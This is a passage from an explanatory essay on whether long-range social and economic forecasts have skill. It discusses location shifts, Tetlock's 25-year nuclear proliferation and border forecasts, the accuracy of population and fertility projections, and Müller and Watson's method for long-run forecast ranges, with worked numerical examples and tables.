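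Holmes's choice between two stations is not continuous, so any definite public forecast of it fails. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), Morgenstern and John von Neumann assigned payoffs to the outcomes and calculated that Holmes should get off early with a probability of 60 percent. Holmes gains nothing by departing from that probability even if Moriarty knows it, so a probability forecast can stay correct after it is published.

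Many forecasts do not defeat themselves. A prediction that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, and a forecast of how many seventy-year-olds a country will have in ten years changes almost nobody's behavior. A self-defeating forecast can also be very useful despite a large error, as when a health ministry predicts 10,000 deaths and responds with a vaccination campaign that limits them to 1,000. The ministry can avoid the apparent failure by forecasting deaths without a campaign, but nobody can check that forecast directly once the campaign takes place.

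Robert Lucas applied a similar argument to economic policy in 1976. Economists had estimated from past data how much unemployment fell when inflation rose, and many thought governments could use this relationship to create jobs. Lucas pointed out that people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. If a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect high inflation, and the extra jobs disappear. A model fitted to data from one policy is therefore a poor guide to the effects of another, even if it fits that data perfectly.

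Lucas thought changes in how people react to policy mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts. They should matter more at long lead times, because a government is likely to change its policies several times in twenty years. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, replies that economic forecasts seldom fail because of changed reactions. He simulated two linked series with 120 observations each. Halfway through, three of the four coefficients linking each series to the past changed sign, while the averages stayed the same. Statistical tests detected this break in fewer than a quarter of the 1,000 simulations, even when they used its true date.

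Such a break can ruin policy advice without making forecasts noticeably worse. Hendry found that a model fitted across the break gave misleading estimates of how the two series respond to shocks. But his reply holds for forecasts only while the averages stay the same, and he accepts that policy changes usually shift the averages too.

### Events without known probabilities

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the probabilities or measure them from many similar cases, as a fire insurer does, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual for that. John Maynard Keynes made the point about long lead times in a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*, writing that "we simply do not know" such things as the price of copper and the interest rate twenty years ahead.

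Taleb's version, in *The Black Swan* (2007), concerns rare events so large that they dominate the total. Suppose annual losses from a type of disaster follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to 1/x^1.25. About 40 percent of the long-run average loss comes from years worse than the once-in-a-century level, but more than a third of hundred-year records contain no such year. A forecaster with one of those records would greatly underestimate the average and could not detect the mistake from the data.

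*Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) argues that unpredictability also comes from not knowing how averages will shift in the future. In a stationary world, theorems guarantee that the best forecast from incomplete information is still right on average. They no longer guarantee this when the average can shift in ways nobody foresees.

The usual reply to Knight and Keynes is that a probability can express a degree of belief, which others can score even if nobody can derive it from a table of similar cases. If experts give some events a 20 percent chance and others 2 percent, and the first kind happen much more often, the probabilities contain information. Keynes also thought that uncertainty varied by subject. In the same article, he called life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so.

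Taleb's argument is strongest for averages and totals. In a joint 2013 paper, he and Tetlock agreed that predicting whether an event will happen is quite different from predicting how large its consequences will be. A forecaster can be good at judging which countries will go to war in the next decade and still have little idea how many people those wars will kill.

### Why shifts in an average do the most damage

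These arguments explain why a society might change in unforeseen ways, but not which changes spoil a forecast. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) divides forecast error into seven sources. The important difference is whether a source makes forecasts miss repeatedly in the same direction or only makes the misses larger.

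| Source of error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| The average or trend changes after the forecast | Repeated misses in one direction |
| The series' dependence on its past changes | Larger misses in both directions |
| The model has the wrong average for past data, for example after an unnoticed break | Repeated misses in one direction |
| The model omits a relevant variable or past value | Larger misses in both directions |
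| The latest data are wrong | Misses in one direction if the data err that way |
| The forecaster estimates parameters from limited data | Larger misses in both directions |
| New shocks occur | Larger misses in both directions |

They call a sudden change in the average or trend a *location shift*, and they consider unforeseen shifts the main reason forecasts fail badly. Good tests can usually find a wrong average in past data, and statistical agencies eventually correct wrong figures, but no test of past data can reveal a shift that has not happened yet.

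Suppose, for example, that unemployment is at its average of 5 percent, and that deviations from the average again shrink to 80 percent of their size each year. Changes in the labor market then raise the average to 7 percent, but nobody notices and forecasters keep predicting 5 percent. Unemployment rises gradually toward its new average, so the expected forecast error is 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.2 points four years ahead and 1.8 points ten years ahead.

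Now suppose the average stays at 5 percent, but deviations begin to fade faster, halving each year. A forecast made when unemployment is 7 percent will be 0.6 points too high after one year. After ten years it will be 0.2 points too high, because unemployment will be close to 5 percent under either rule. At long lead times, a change in persistence causes little error, while a shift in the average causes an error close to the full size of the shift.

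Frequent updating does not solve the problem if forecasters keep the old average of 5 percent. Once unemployment has settled at 7 percent, they expect it to move a fifth of the way back toward 5, so they predict 6.6 percent every year and are always 0.4 points too low. Clements and Hendry show that the standard economic forecasting models, which pull variables back toward an estimated long-run relationship, all have this weakness.

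### A shift in a growth rate

A change in growth can cause even larger forecast errors over long periods. Suppose an economy has grown by 3 percent a year, with independent shocks of about 2 percent, and growth falls to 1 percent just after a forecaster extends the old trend. The table gives the errors in the forecast size of the economy, in percentage points, ignoring compounding.

| Lead time in years | Typical error from shocks | Error from slower growth | Share of expected squared error due to slower growth |
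|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 10 | 83% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 20 | 91% |
| 20 | 8.9 | 40 | 95% |

In the first year, the shift to lower growth is hard to tell from an ordinary bad year. Over twenty years, it accounts for nearly all of the expected squared error, and with compounding the forecast is 48 percent too high. Clements and Hendry rank shifts in growth rates as less harmful than shifts in long-run levels, but they mostly analyze forecasts one period ahead, where a change of a point or two in growth has little effect. At long lead times the ranking can reverse, because the effect of lower growth accumulates.

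### Evidence that the rules change

Political instability offers a direct test of whether the same rules continue to govern social processes. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model that distinguished countries about to become unstable from stable ones two years ahead, with more than 80 percent accuracy. Its most important predictor was the type of political system, and partial democracies with strong factional conflict were at particularly high risk.

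*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) tested the model over a longer period. Its predictive power varied a great deal and peaked in 1995–2004, the years that Goldstone and colleagues had used to check it on new data. In more recent years it performed relatively poorly. The Arab uprisings, which overturned or shook several autocracies, did not account for the whole decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

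This is good evidence for the skeptics, because the model had passed a test on data not used to build it and still lost accuracy. It also predicted only two years ahead, and a twenty-year forecast based on the same relationships would be less reliable. But part of the decline may be luck. Instability is rare, and a model that does exceptionally well in one decade will probably do less well in the next even if nothing has changed. A model that loses accuracy may also still predict better than the base rate.

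Price patterns can change abruptly. In *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024) developed a test for a lasting change in a model's average squared error. The test allows for series in which shocks fade very slowly, because older tests too often mistake the long swings in such series for breaks. They found that the energy crisis that began in 2021 caused a breakdown in the accuracy of European electricity price forecasts. Results for the United States were mixed, so the crisis did not affect forecasts equally in every market.

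### Repairing forecasts after a break

Forecasters can recover from a break by giving more weight to the latest data. In the unemployment example, someone who predicts no change also misses by 0.4 points in the first year, but the expected miss then shrinks to 0.32, 0.26 and so on as unemployment approaches 7 percent. If no break occurs, this forecaster's squared error one year ahead is about 11 percent higher than that of someone using the correct model. Clements and Hendry describe the growth-rate version, which predicts that the latest change will repeat. It works without understanding the break because the latest change already contains the break's effects. They add that such a method follows events closely after they happen and does not really forecast them.

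Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, measured how much the date of a break matters. They generated artificial monthly series of 144 observations, in five batches of 300. They then made a copy of each series that was identical up to a chosen month and permanently shifted from then on. The shift was three times the median standard deviation of the series. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions:

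- Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month one year earlier.
- AutoETS is a smoothing method that uses the whole record.
- NHITS is a neural network that, in this test, used only the latest 18 months as input.

The table shows how much the shift increased the average absolute error. Without a break, the errors were 1.01, 0.81 and 0.72 respectively.

| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
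|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months after | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

Six months after the shift, AutoETS had absorbed most of it, and its error was only 19 percent higher than without a break. The network's error nearly tripled, because its 18 months of input mixed the two levels. Seasonal Naive still copied values from before the shift for some of the months. All three methods recovered almost completely once the break lay far enough back. (The network's 0.33 at 18 months varied so much between batches that it may be largely chance.)

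When the shift came during the forecast period, every method's error more than doubled, and the methods that had adapted best to old breaks had no advantage. The series were artificial, each with one clean jump, which is easier to recognize than most social change. The result supports the skeptics especially on long lead times, because if a break has a 3 percent chance of occurring each year, nearly half of all twenty-year forecasts will span at least one.

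Adapting quickly can also fail to help at long lead times. In the growth example, a forecaster who notices the slowdown after one year could extend that year's growth rate instead of the old 3 percent. This removes the bias, but a single year's growth is typically 2 points away from the true rate, as far off as the old rate was. The typical error twenty years ahead is about 41 points with either method. Waiting for five years of new data and averaging them roughly halves that error.

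### What would count against the skeptics

Tetlock and colleagues treat radical skepticism as a null hypothesis, under which expertise should add nothing to accuracy at long lead times. To refute it, forecasters would need a record of dated predictions, made ten or more years ahead, that beat the best simple benchmark on questions someone else had chosen. The questions should be neither hopeless, such as naming a president 25 years in advance, nor trivial, such as whether Pakistan or Iceland was more likely to build nuclear weapons. The record should also cover several separate periods, with at least one structural break, because extending a trend can look like skill for as long as the trend lasts.

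A more specific prediction also follows from each argument. If small accidents quickly overwhelm everything, skill should vanish at about the same lead time for totals as for individual cases. If Popper's argument is the main obstacle, long-range forecasts should fail mostly where new discoveries matter, and do better on things like a population's age structure. If people's reactions to forecasts are the problem, published forecasts should do worse than secret ones. And if probabilities for unusual events are meaningless, events that forecasters give a 20 percent chance should happen no more often than events they give 2 percent.

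A skeptic who wants to test the claim that long-range social forecasts have little value has to state, before anyone knows the outcomes, a subject and a lead time at which forecasts should have no skill. Good calibration would not refute the claim, because a forecaster can achieve it by staying close to the base rate. A few famous failures would not prove it either, since even skilful forecasters will miss some breaks in trend.

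## The case that predictability fades at different rates

Moderate meliorists accept much of the skeptics' reasoning but deny that it applies equally to every subject. In their view, no single limit exists, because exchange rates may become unpredictable well before five years while the number of pensioners may stay predictable for much longer. Tetlock and colleagues admit that defenders of this position can blame any failure on the choice of subject. To make the position testable, its defenders have to say beforehand which subjects should stay predictable, and why.

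### What slows the decline

Many social quantities are stocks that change slowly because each year adds or removes only a small part. Suppose a country demolishes 2 percent of its housing every year, and the amount of new building varies independently from year to year. Next year's stock is then 98 percent of this year's plus new building. This is the first-order autoregression again, with φ = 0.98, so a forecast of the housing stock has a skill of 0.67 at ten years and 0.45 at twenty. A forecast of annual building has no skill even at one year. For a stock that loses 20 percent each year, as a firm's laptops might, skill at ten years would be only 0.01.

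Populations are stocks too. Everyone who will be over 20 in twenty years is already alive. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the National Research Council's review of population forecasting, points out that populations turn over slowly because most of their members survive at least another thirty years. A mistaken forecast of birth rates therefore at first affects only the number of children.

Institutions such as borders, constitutions and alliances seldom change, because many people would have to act together to change them and attempts provoke resistance. For example, a government that comes close to building a nuclear weapon may face sanctions, a military strike or an ally's offer of protection. Tetlock and colleagues call such self-correcting reactions negative feedback, and meliorists expect them to stop many small accidents from growing.

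When institutions are stable, forecasts of no change are usually accurate, but they show no skill because anyone can make them. Skill comes from knowing which institutions are fragile, and it lasts as long as the same ones stay fragile. Suppose one country in ten has a 4 percent chance each year of losing territory, and the other nine each have a 0.1 percent chance. A forecaster who knows these risks will put the chance of a loss within five years at 18 percent for the fragile country and 0.5 percent for each of the others. Over 25 years, the chances are 64 and 2.5 percent. Measured by the Brier score, skill against the overall base rate rises from 0.13 at five years to 0.43 at 25. This rise depends on the risks staying constant and on forecasting whether a loss will happen at any time before a given date.

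Cycles can also be predicted far ahead, but only if the calendar or biology keeps them regular. A forecaster can be fairly sure that toy sales will peak in December twenty years from now. Business cycles are less regular. If they last eight years on average, and their lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of two years, the date of the fourth peak from now is uncertain by about four years. That is half a cycle, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the economy will be in a boom or a slump at that time.

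### Forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock and colleagues tested the meliorist view on political forecasts with lead times of up to 25 years. Earlier evidence on such forecasts had been anecdotal. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question for 21 candidates and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers scored the last of these forecasts in 2022.

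Topics qualified if between 5 and 25 percent of cases changed over 25 years. The nuclear cases were countries that had a weapons program, had abandoned one or could plausibly build a bomb. The border cases were disputes and separatist movements that an attentive newspaper reader could see or imagine. Over 25 years, 12 percent of the nuclear cases and 23 percent of the border cases changed.

Four of the 1988 forecasters counted as proliferation specialists because they had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons. In 1997, specialists had to have written on their subject, and 11 qualified on proliferation and 9 on borders. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed.

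| Subject | Lead time | Share that changed | Base-rate forecast | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Proliferation | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

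Across all lead times, proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Both groups were well calibrated, and nearly all the difference came from resolution. At 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9 percent to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

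These rounded scores imply that, at 25 years, skill on proliferation was about 0.5 for specialists and about 0.2 for other forecasters. On borders, both groups' skill fell from about a third at five and ten years to about 0.1 at 25 years.

The forecasters' error also grew at different rates. Their Brier score rose by about 0.002 per year of lead time on proliferation and 0.005 on borders. The base-rate forecast gets worse too, because more cases change over a longer period. Its score rose by about 0.003 a year on proliferation and 0.004 on borders. The forecasters' error therefore grew more slowly than the base-rate forecast's on proliferation and faster on borders, as meliorists would expect.

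Nuclear proliferation may stay predictable for longer because building a bomb takes years of preparation and follows well-understood engineering. In 1997, a participant argued that many states could build a bomb but faced strong deterrents, that India and Pakistan were about to declare theirs, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

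Forecasters mostly raised their probabilities too little as lead time increased. If risk is constant, a 10 percent chance over five years implies a 41 percent chance over 25, but most forecasters who gave a five-year probability of 10 percent or more gave a 25-year probability below the one it implied. Proliferation specialists came closest to the implied figures. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, which suggests that much of their disagreement about that period was noise.

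### How much the 25-year result proves

The proliferation result depends on only three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons within weeks of each other, so those two events were not independent. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because they were on both the 1988 and the 1997 lists, so five of the 42 cases had positive outcomes. The study's significance tests treat 126 combinations of case and lead time as separate observations, although a single explosion can decide the outcome at all three lead times. The reported significance levels therefore overstate the strength of the evidence.

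All the nuclear tests came between 1 and 18 years after the forecasts, so the 25-year scores mostly reflect foresight about the first two decades and a correct expectation that no other country would follow. Border changes are a harder test because four of the nine came more than ten years after the forecast. Judging by the published averages, non-specialists gave those four a probability of at most about 35 percent, compared with 14 percent for borders that did not change. This is some sign of skill, but with only four cases it could be luck.

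The researchers also chose topics on which forecasters had a chance, and they call their questions a deliberately biased sample, so the results don't show how well experts predict politics in general. The specialists kept their advantage when the researchers looked only at the three countries that tested weapons, and when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. Their advantage therefore did not depend only on candidates such as Sweden and Brazil, which skeptics can say were easy to dismiss.

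Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores. Answering zero when the true chance is 4 percent adds 0.0016 to the expected score, while the proliferation specialists' average advantage was 0.023. But the scale is too coarse to show whether anyone could tell a 1 percent risk from a 4 percent risk, which matters a great deal for rare disasters.

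The base-rate benchmark was calculated with hindsight, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how many cases would change. But it was easier to beat in another way, since it assigned Sweden the same probability as Pakistan. A tougher benchmark would be a crude rule that assigns 50 percent to every candidate with an active weapons program or an undeclared nuclear capability, and zero to the rest. Tetlock and colleagues mention programs in Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya, and undeclared capabilities in India and Israel, which were on the 1988 list only. With these countries, the rule scores 0.07 at 25 years, slightly better than the non-specialists' 0.08 and worse than the specialists' 0.05. The specialists therefore seem to have known more than which countries had programs.

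History could also have gone differently. In 1997 proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent, and the others put it at 13 percent. If such a war had broken out, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10-year and 25-year questions about nuclear war would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73.

Proliferation is a plausible exception to the skeptics' view that long-range skill is impossible on every subject, and even one exception counts against that view. The study cannot show how common such exceptions are. It also cannot show when skill on proliferation runs out, because that skill was still positive at 25 years. The researchers extend their error curves to 50 and 100 years, but compare them with a forecast of 50 percent for every case, a much weaker benchmark than the base rate. Later tournaments such as the Good Judgment Project collected far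 more forecasts, but over much shorter lead times.

### Population totals, births and migration

Population forecasts have a longer record and can be checked against censuses. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz compared 1,000 forecasts with what happened, as he recounts in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (1982). He concluded in 1981 that forecasts are informative for the next ten or twenty years, but that nobody knows what the population will be more than about 25 years ahead.

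Forecasts of total world population have been more accurate. In 1958 the UN projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, which was 3.6 percent too high by the National Research Council's count. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that most UN projections since 1968 were within 1 to 2 percent of the latest estimates and none was off by more than 5 percent. The Council, which used older estimates of the actual population, put the error of the 1968 projection for 2000 at 7 percent.

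A small percentage error does not by itself mean high skill, because skill is measured against a benchmark forecast. The world had about 2.9 billion people in 1958, so a forecast of no change by 2000 would have missed by more than half. The UN's skill against that benchmark is above 0.99. But population was growing by roughly 1.9 percent a year, and extending that rate to 2000 gives 6.4 billion. The UN's skill against this second benchmark is only about 0.6.

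In world totals, errors for different countries partly cancel and migration has no effect. For individual countries, the Council found an average error of 4.8 percent at five years and 17 percent at thirty. The error grew 3.5-fold as the lead time grew sixfold. Independent yearly shocks would have produced only a 2.4-fold increase, which suggests that forecasters were extending growth rates that were wrong from the start. An error of 17 percent may be tolerable for a country that grows by 2 percent a year, because its population will be 81 percent larger after thirty years. The same error would make a forecast useless for a country whose population hardly changes, although errors in industrial countries were smaller than average.

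The errors also depended on age, much as the argument about people already born implies. For the large world regions, forecasts of the number of people aged about 15 to 64 were within 2 percent. In fifteen-year forecasts for Europe and Northern America, the UN overestimated the number of children under five by 12 percent. It also underestimated the number of people aged 80 and over by 12 percent, because death rates fell faster than forecasters assumed.

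Forecasts of fertility are much less accurate than forecasts of population totals. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen-year forecasts of the average number of children per woman in 144 countries and territories, starting in 1995, 2000 and 2006. The UN's model had a typical error of about 9 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for extending each country's recent trend. A neural network did about as well as the UN's model.

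An error in forecasting fertility affects the total population slowly at first. Suppose births each year equal 1.5 percent of a country's population, and fertility runs 9 percent below forecast for fifteen years. There are then 9 percent fewer children under 15 than forecast, but the total population is only 2 percent smaller. Later the error compounds, because fewer people grow up to become parents. If fertility stays 9 percent below forecast, births will be about 17 percent too low in the next generation and about 25 percent too low in the one after that.

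The UN's model did particularly badly where fertility was already very low, because it predicted too much recovery. In 2006 fertility was below 1.2 children per woman in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea. The UN's model, the neural network and a simpler statistical model all predicted a rise, but fertility fell in all four places. Forecasters had little history to learn from. By 2006 fertility had fallen below 1.5 in 55 countries and territories. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest level, but in 32 of those 40 it has since dropped below 1.5 again.

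Sudden falls from high fertility can also cause forecast errors. Keilman (1998) describes an earlier evaluation which found that UN projections made between 1950 and 1970 consistently overestimated population growth in developing countries after 1960. The main reason was that China's population growth slowed rapidly.

Migration is hard to predict at any lead time. The National Research Council found that forecasters got the direction of net migration right in only 60 percent of cases, barely better than chance. Migration contributed at least as much as fertility to the error in country totals, and its effect was about the same in short and long projections. Demographers can count survivors decades ahead and roughly predict births for perhaps fifteen years, but they can hardly predict migration at all, and a single population forecast combines all three.

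Most people alive in 2100 will have been born after today's forecasts were made, and those forecasts differ widely. In 2019 the UN expected the world population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and keep growing. In 2022, as Our World in Data notes, it expected a peak of 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author now expect a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻.

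Small differences in assumed fertility are enough to cause such gaps. For 2100, the UN assumes about 1.8 children per woman, and the Global Burden of Disease project, a rival forecaster, assumes 1.59. If a population needs 2.1 children per woman to stay constant, each generation is 14 percent smaller than the last under the UN's assumption and 24 percent smaller under the project's.

### When useful information returns at longer lead times

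Predictability can also fall and then rise again as lead time increases. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, describes this with a *forecastability profile*, which gives the largest possible improvement over the benchmark at each lead time. The benchmark here is a forecast that always uses the long-run distribution of outcomes. Catt scores forecasts by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The largest possible improvement is then

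forecastability = uncertainty about the future value − uncertainty that remains given the forecaster's information.

Information theorists call this difference mutual information. If the forecaster's information is a single number whose correlation with the future value is ρ, and the two are jointly normal, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.51, and one of 0.3 gives 0.05. Skill measured by squared error is ρ², which is 0.64 and 0.09 for the same two correlations.

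Catt then selects the lead times at which forecastability is high enough to make forecasting worth the effort. In an invented example, a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern is forecastable enough at lead times of 1 to 4 months and again at 11 to 13 months, but not in between. Someone who tests each month in turn and stops at the first failure would put the limit at four months, although the content horizon could be as long as thirteen.

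Real series have a milder version of this pattern. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, measured how strongly the latest value was related to later ones in 47,992 monthly series from a forecasting competition. This relationship typically weakened by 51 to 61 percent between lead times of 1 and 18 months, depending on the type of series, though all six types had a small peak near 12 months. The measure correlated only weakly with forecast accuracy (rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.13 for two standard methods). But the tenth of series with the strongest relationship had median errors 29 to 37 percent lower than the tenth with the weakest.

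The dip in the middle arises partly because the forecaster uses so little information. Someone who forecasts today's value from data up to five months ago also has all the data that were available twelve months ago, so the seven extra months of data cannot make the best possible forecast worse. For a stationary series, forecastability therefore never rises with lead time if the forecaster makes full use of a complete record, but it can rise if the forecaster uses only the latest value, as in Catt's test of monthly series.

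School enrollment is a simple example. This year's births are a very good guide to the number of six-year-olds six years from now, but a poor guide to the number one to five years from now. With birth records for the past six years, a planner can forecast the number of six-year-olds well at every lead time up to six years, apart from the effects of migration.

Skill can also return at longer lead times because some dates are easier to predict than others. In January, a shopkeeper can forecast December's toy sales with more skill than June's if the benchmark is the average of all months, because December sales are reliably far above it. That advantage disappears if the benchmark is the average of past Decembers.

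## The case for long-range forecasts stated as ranges

A forecaster who cannot tell whether an economy will grow by 1.5 or 2.5 percent a year over the next half century may still know that growth will probably fall between those figures. Supporters of the third view of long-range forecasting think such ranges are useful if outcomes fall inside them as often as the forecaster claims. A range can meet this standard even if its central value has no skill because it only repeats the benchmark, the long-run average.

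Pension systems need ranges for the distant future because workers contribute decades before they retire. The US Congressional Budget Office forecasts growth 75 years ahead and uses the uncertainty in those forecasts to estimate the probability that the Social Security trust fund will run out (Müller and Watson 2016, *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*). In forecasts that began in 2004, its 80 percent range for average growth in output per person was about 1.3 to 2.5 percent a year. After 75 years, output per person would be 2.6 times as large at the lower rate and 6.4 times as large at the higher one.

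Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, mention other users of long-range forecasts. The economist William Nordhaus used forecasts of output per person to 2100, and the uncertainty around them, to study climate policy. Investors trade contracts on average inflation over periods of up to 30 years. Energy companies and governments plan far ahead, and many of them rely on official projections that come without probabilities.

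### Müller and Watson's method

Müller and Watson forecast the average of a series over a future period, such as average growth over the next 25 years, instead of its value in the final year. Booms and slumps partly cancel in an average. If yearly growth has independent shocks with variance σ² around a constant mean, and the forecaster has m years of data, the error variance for the average over h years is σ²(1/h + 1/m). This is the earlier formula for a random walk with an estimated drift, divided by h². If σ is 2.5 percentage points and there are 68 years of data, the typical error is 0.85 points for a ten-year average and 0.47 points for a fifty-year average.

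They then discard the fast movements in the data by summarizing the record with its average and 12 smooth waves. The slowest wave completes half a cycle over the whole record, and the fastest completes six. For US data from 1947 to 2014, the fastest wave lasts about 11 years, so the summary leaves out most of the ups and downs of ordinary business cycles. How inflation moves from one quarter to the next is a poor guide to whether it will stay high for a generation, and a model fitted to those quick movements can be badly wrong about the slow ones.

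This step also shows how little information a long series contains. About 270 quarterly figures shrink to 13 numbers, and weekly figures would hardly help, because they trace the same slow movements in more detail. Müller and Watson calculate that with 60 years of data, cycles longer than ten years essentially determine the uncertainty about average growth over the next 30. Sixty years contain only six ten-year cycles and barely one fifty-year swing. A variance estimated from 12 independent numbers has a typical error of about 40 percent.

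The forecaster must also allow for uncertainty about how persistent the series is. Müller and Watson describe persistence with a number, d. When d is 0, the effect of a shock on growth or inflation soon fades, and when d is 1, it is permanent, as in a random walk. Between 0 and 1, shocks fade very slowly, and when d is negative, the series tends to make up for past shortfalls. For US output per person, values from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit the data reasonably well, while for inflation the best fit is about 0.65.

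They calculate a forecast distribution for each d from −0.4 to 1 and average these distributions, giving more weight to values of d that fit the data better. Their 67 percent range for average US inflation over 25 years is 0.3 to 4.8 percent, while assuming that shocks soon fade would have given 2.3 to 4.8 percent.

Averaging over d produces ranges that have the stated coverage on average, but not for every kind of persistence. For the least favorable kinds, a 67 percent range would contain the outcome only 54 percent of the time. Müller and Watson therefore widen the range where necessary until it reaches the stated coverage for every kind of persistence they consider. For average growth in output per person over 25 years, this lowers the bottom of the 90 percent range from 0.7 to −0.3 percent a year.

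The table gives their 67 percent ranges before widening, in percent a year, from US data through 2014.

| Average growth of | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 1.1 to 3.0 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Population | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Consumer prices | 0.4 to 4.5 | 0.3 to 4.8 | 0.2 to 5.1 | 0.1 to 5.3 |

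The range for average output growth narrows with lead time because good and bad years cancel out. The ranges for population and price growth widen because those growth rates drift slowly. The level of output still becomes less certain with lead time. After ten years, output per person is 20 percent higher at the top of the range than at the bottom, and after 75 years it is nearly twice as high.

### What breaks do to the ranges

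Müller and Watson accept that a large enough break after the forecast date can make any method fail. To test their ranges against breaks like those in US data since the Second World War, they simulated 65 years of data and forecast the average over the next 32 or so. In some simulations the level of the series shifted at random dates, and in others its volatility did. The widened 67 percent ranges contained between 65 and 74 percent of the outcomes. The 90 percent ranges sometimes fell short, containing as few as 79 percent of the outcomes when volatility shifted in a very persistent series.

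They also tried the method on real financial data, using 260 days to forecast the average over the next 130. For the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, the widened 67 percent ranges contained 65 percent of outcomes. Ranges calculated on the assumption that shocks soon fade contained only 11 percent. Because the test used 115 periods that don't overlap, it is good evidence for allowing for persistent shocks. But half a year in the bond market involves much less social change than 30 years in a country's history.

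Ranges can also turn out too wide. Müller and Watson used data for 1901 to 1946 to calculate a 67 percent range for average US growth in output per person over the next 46 years. The range ran from 0.1 to 3.7 percent, and actual growth was 2.1 percent. The typical yearly fluctuation fell from 7.8 percentage points before 1947 to 2.4 points afterward. With the lower volatility, the range would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent. But nobody in 1946 knew that the economy would become so stable, and many forecasters expected a return to the conditions of the 1930s.

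### Tests on 150 years of economic data

Lunsford and West tested long-range forecast intervals on ten economic variables in up to 18 countries, most of them rich. Their 136 series each cover roughly 150 years. For each series, they fitted six models to the first 48 years and calculated 68 percent intervals for the average over the following 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward a year and repeated this until the data ran out. They ran the whole test twice, once using only the latest 48 years of data and once using the whole record up to the forecast date.

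Three of the models are simple. One treats each year as independent and varying around a constant average, one is a first-order autoregression, and one is a random walk. The other three are versions of Müller and Watson's method, two with fixed persistence and one with unknown persistence. Lunsford and West treated share returns and growth in output per person, productivity, prices, money and population as plausibly stationary. They treated interest rates, real exchange rates and the investment share of output as plausibly non-stationary.

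The table shows median coverage in percent for four of the models, with the range for the middle half of the results in parentheses. A well-calibrated model would have 68 percent coverage.

| Variables | Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Independent years | 50 (39–66) | 42 (27–63) | 27 (13–59) |
| Stationary | Autoregression | 70 (61–80) | 66 (53–78) | 54 (28–80) |
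| Stationary | Unknown persistence | 73 (66–80) | 67 (55–77) | 58 (32–81) |
| Stationary | Random walk | 95 (90–97) | 98 (95–99) | 100 (98–100) |
| Non-stationary | Independent years | 13 (10–20) | 9 (6–12) | 4 (0–12) |
| Non-stationary | Autoregression | 55 (45–65) | 40 (27–58) | 31 (24–50) |
| Non-stationary | Unknown persistence | 56 (45–66) | 39 (27–56) | 33 (26–52) |
| Non-stationary | Random walk | 70 (58–77) | 72 (39–84) | 78 (44–89) |

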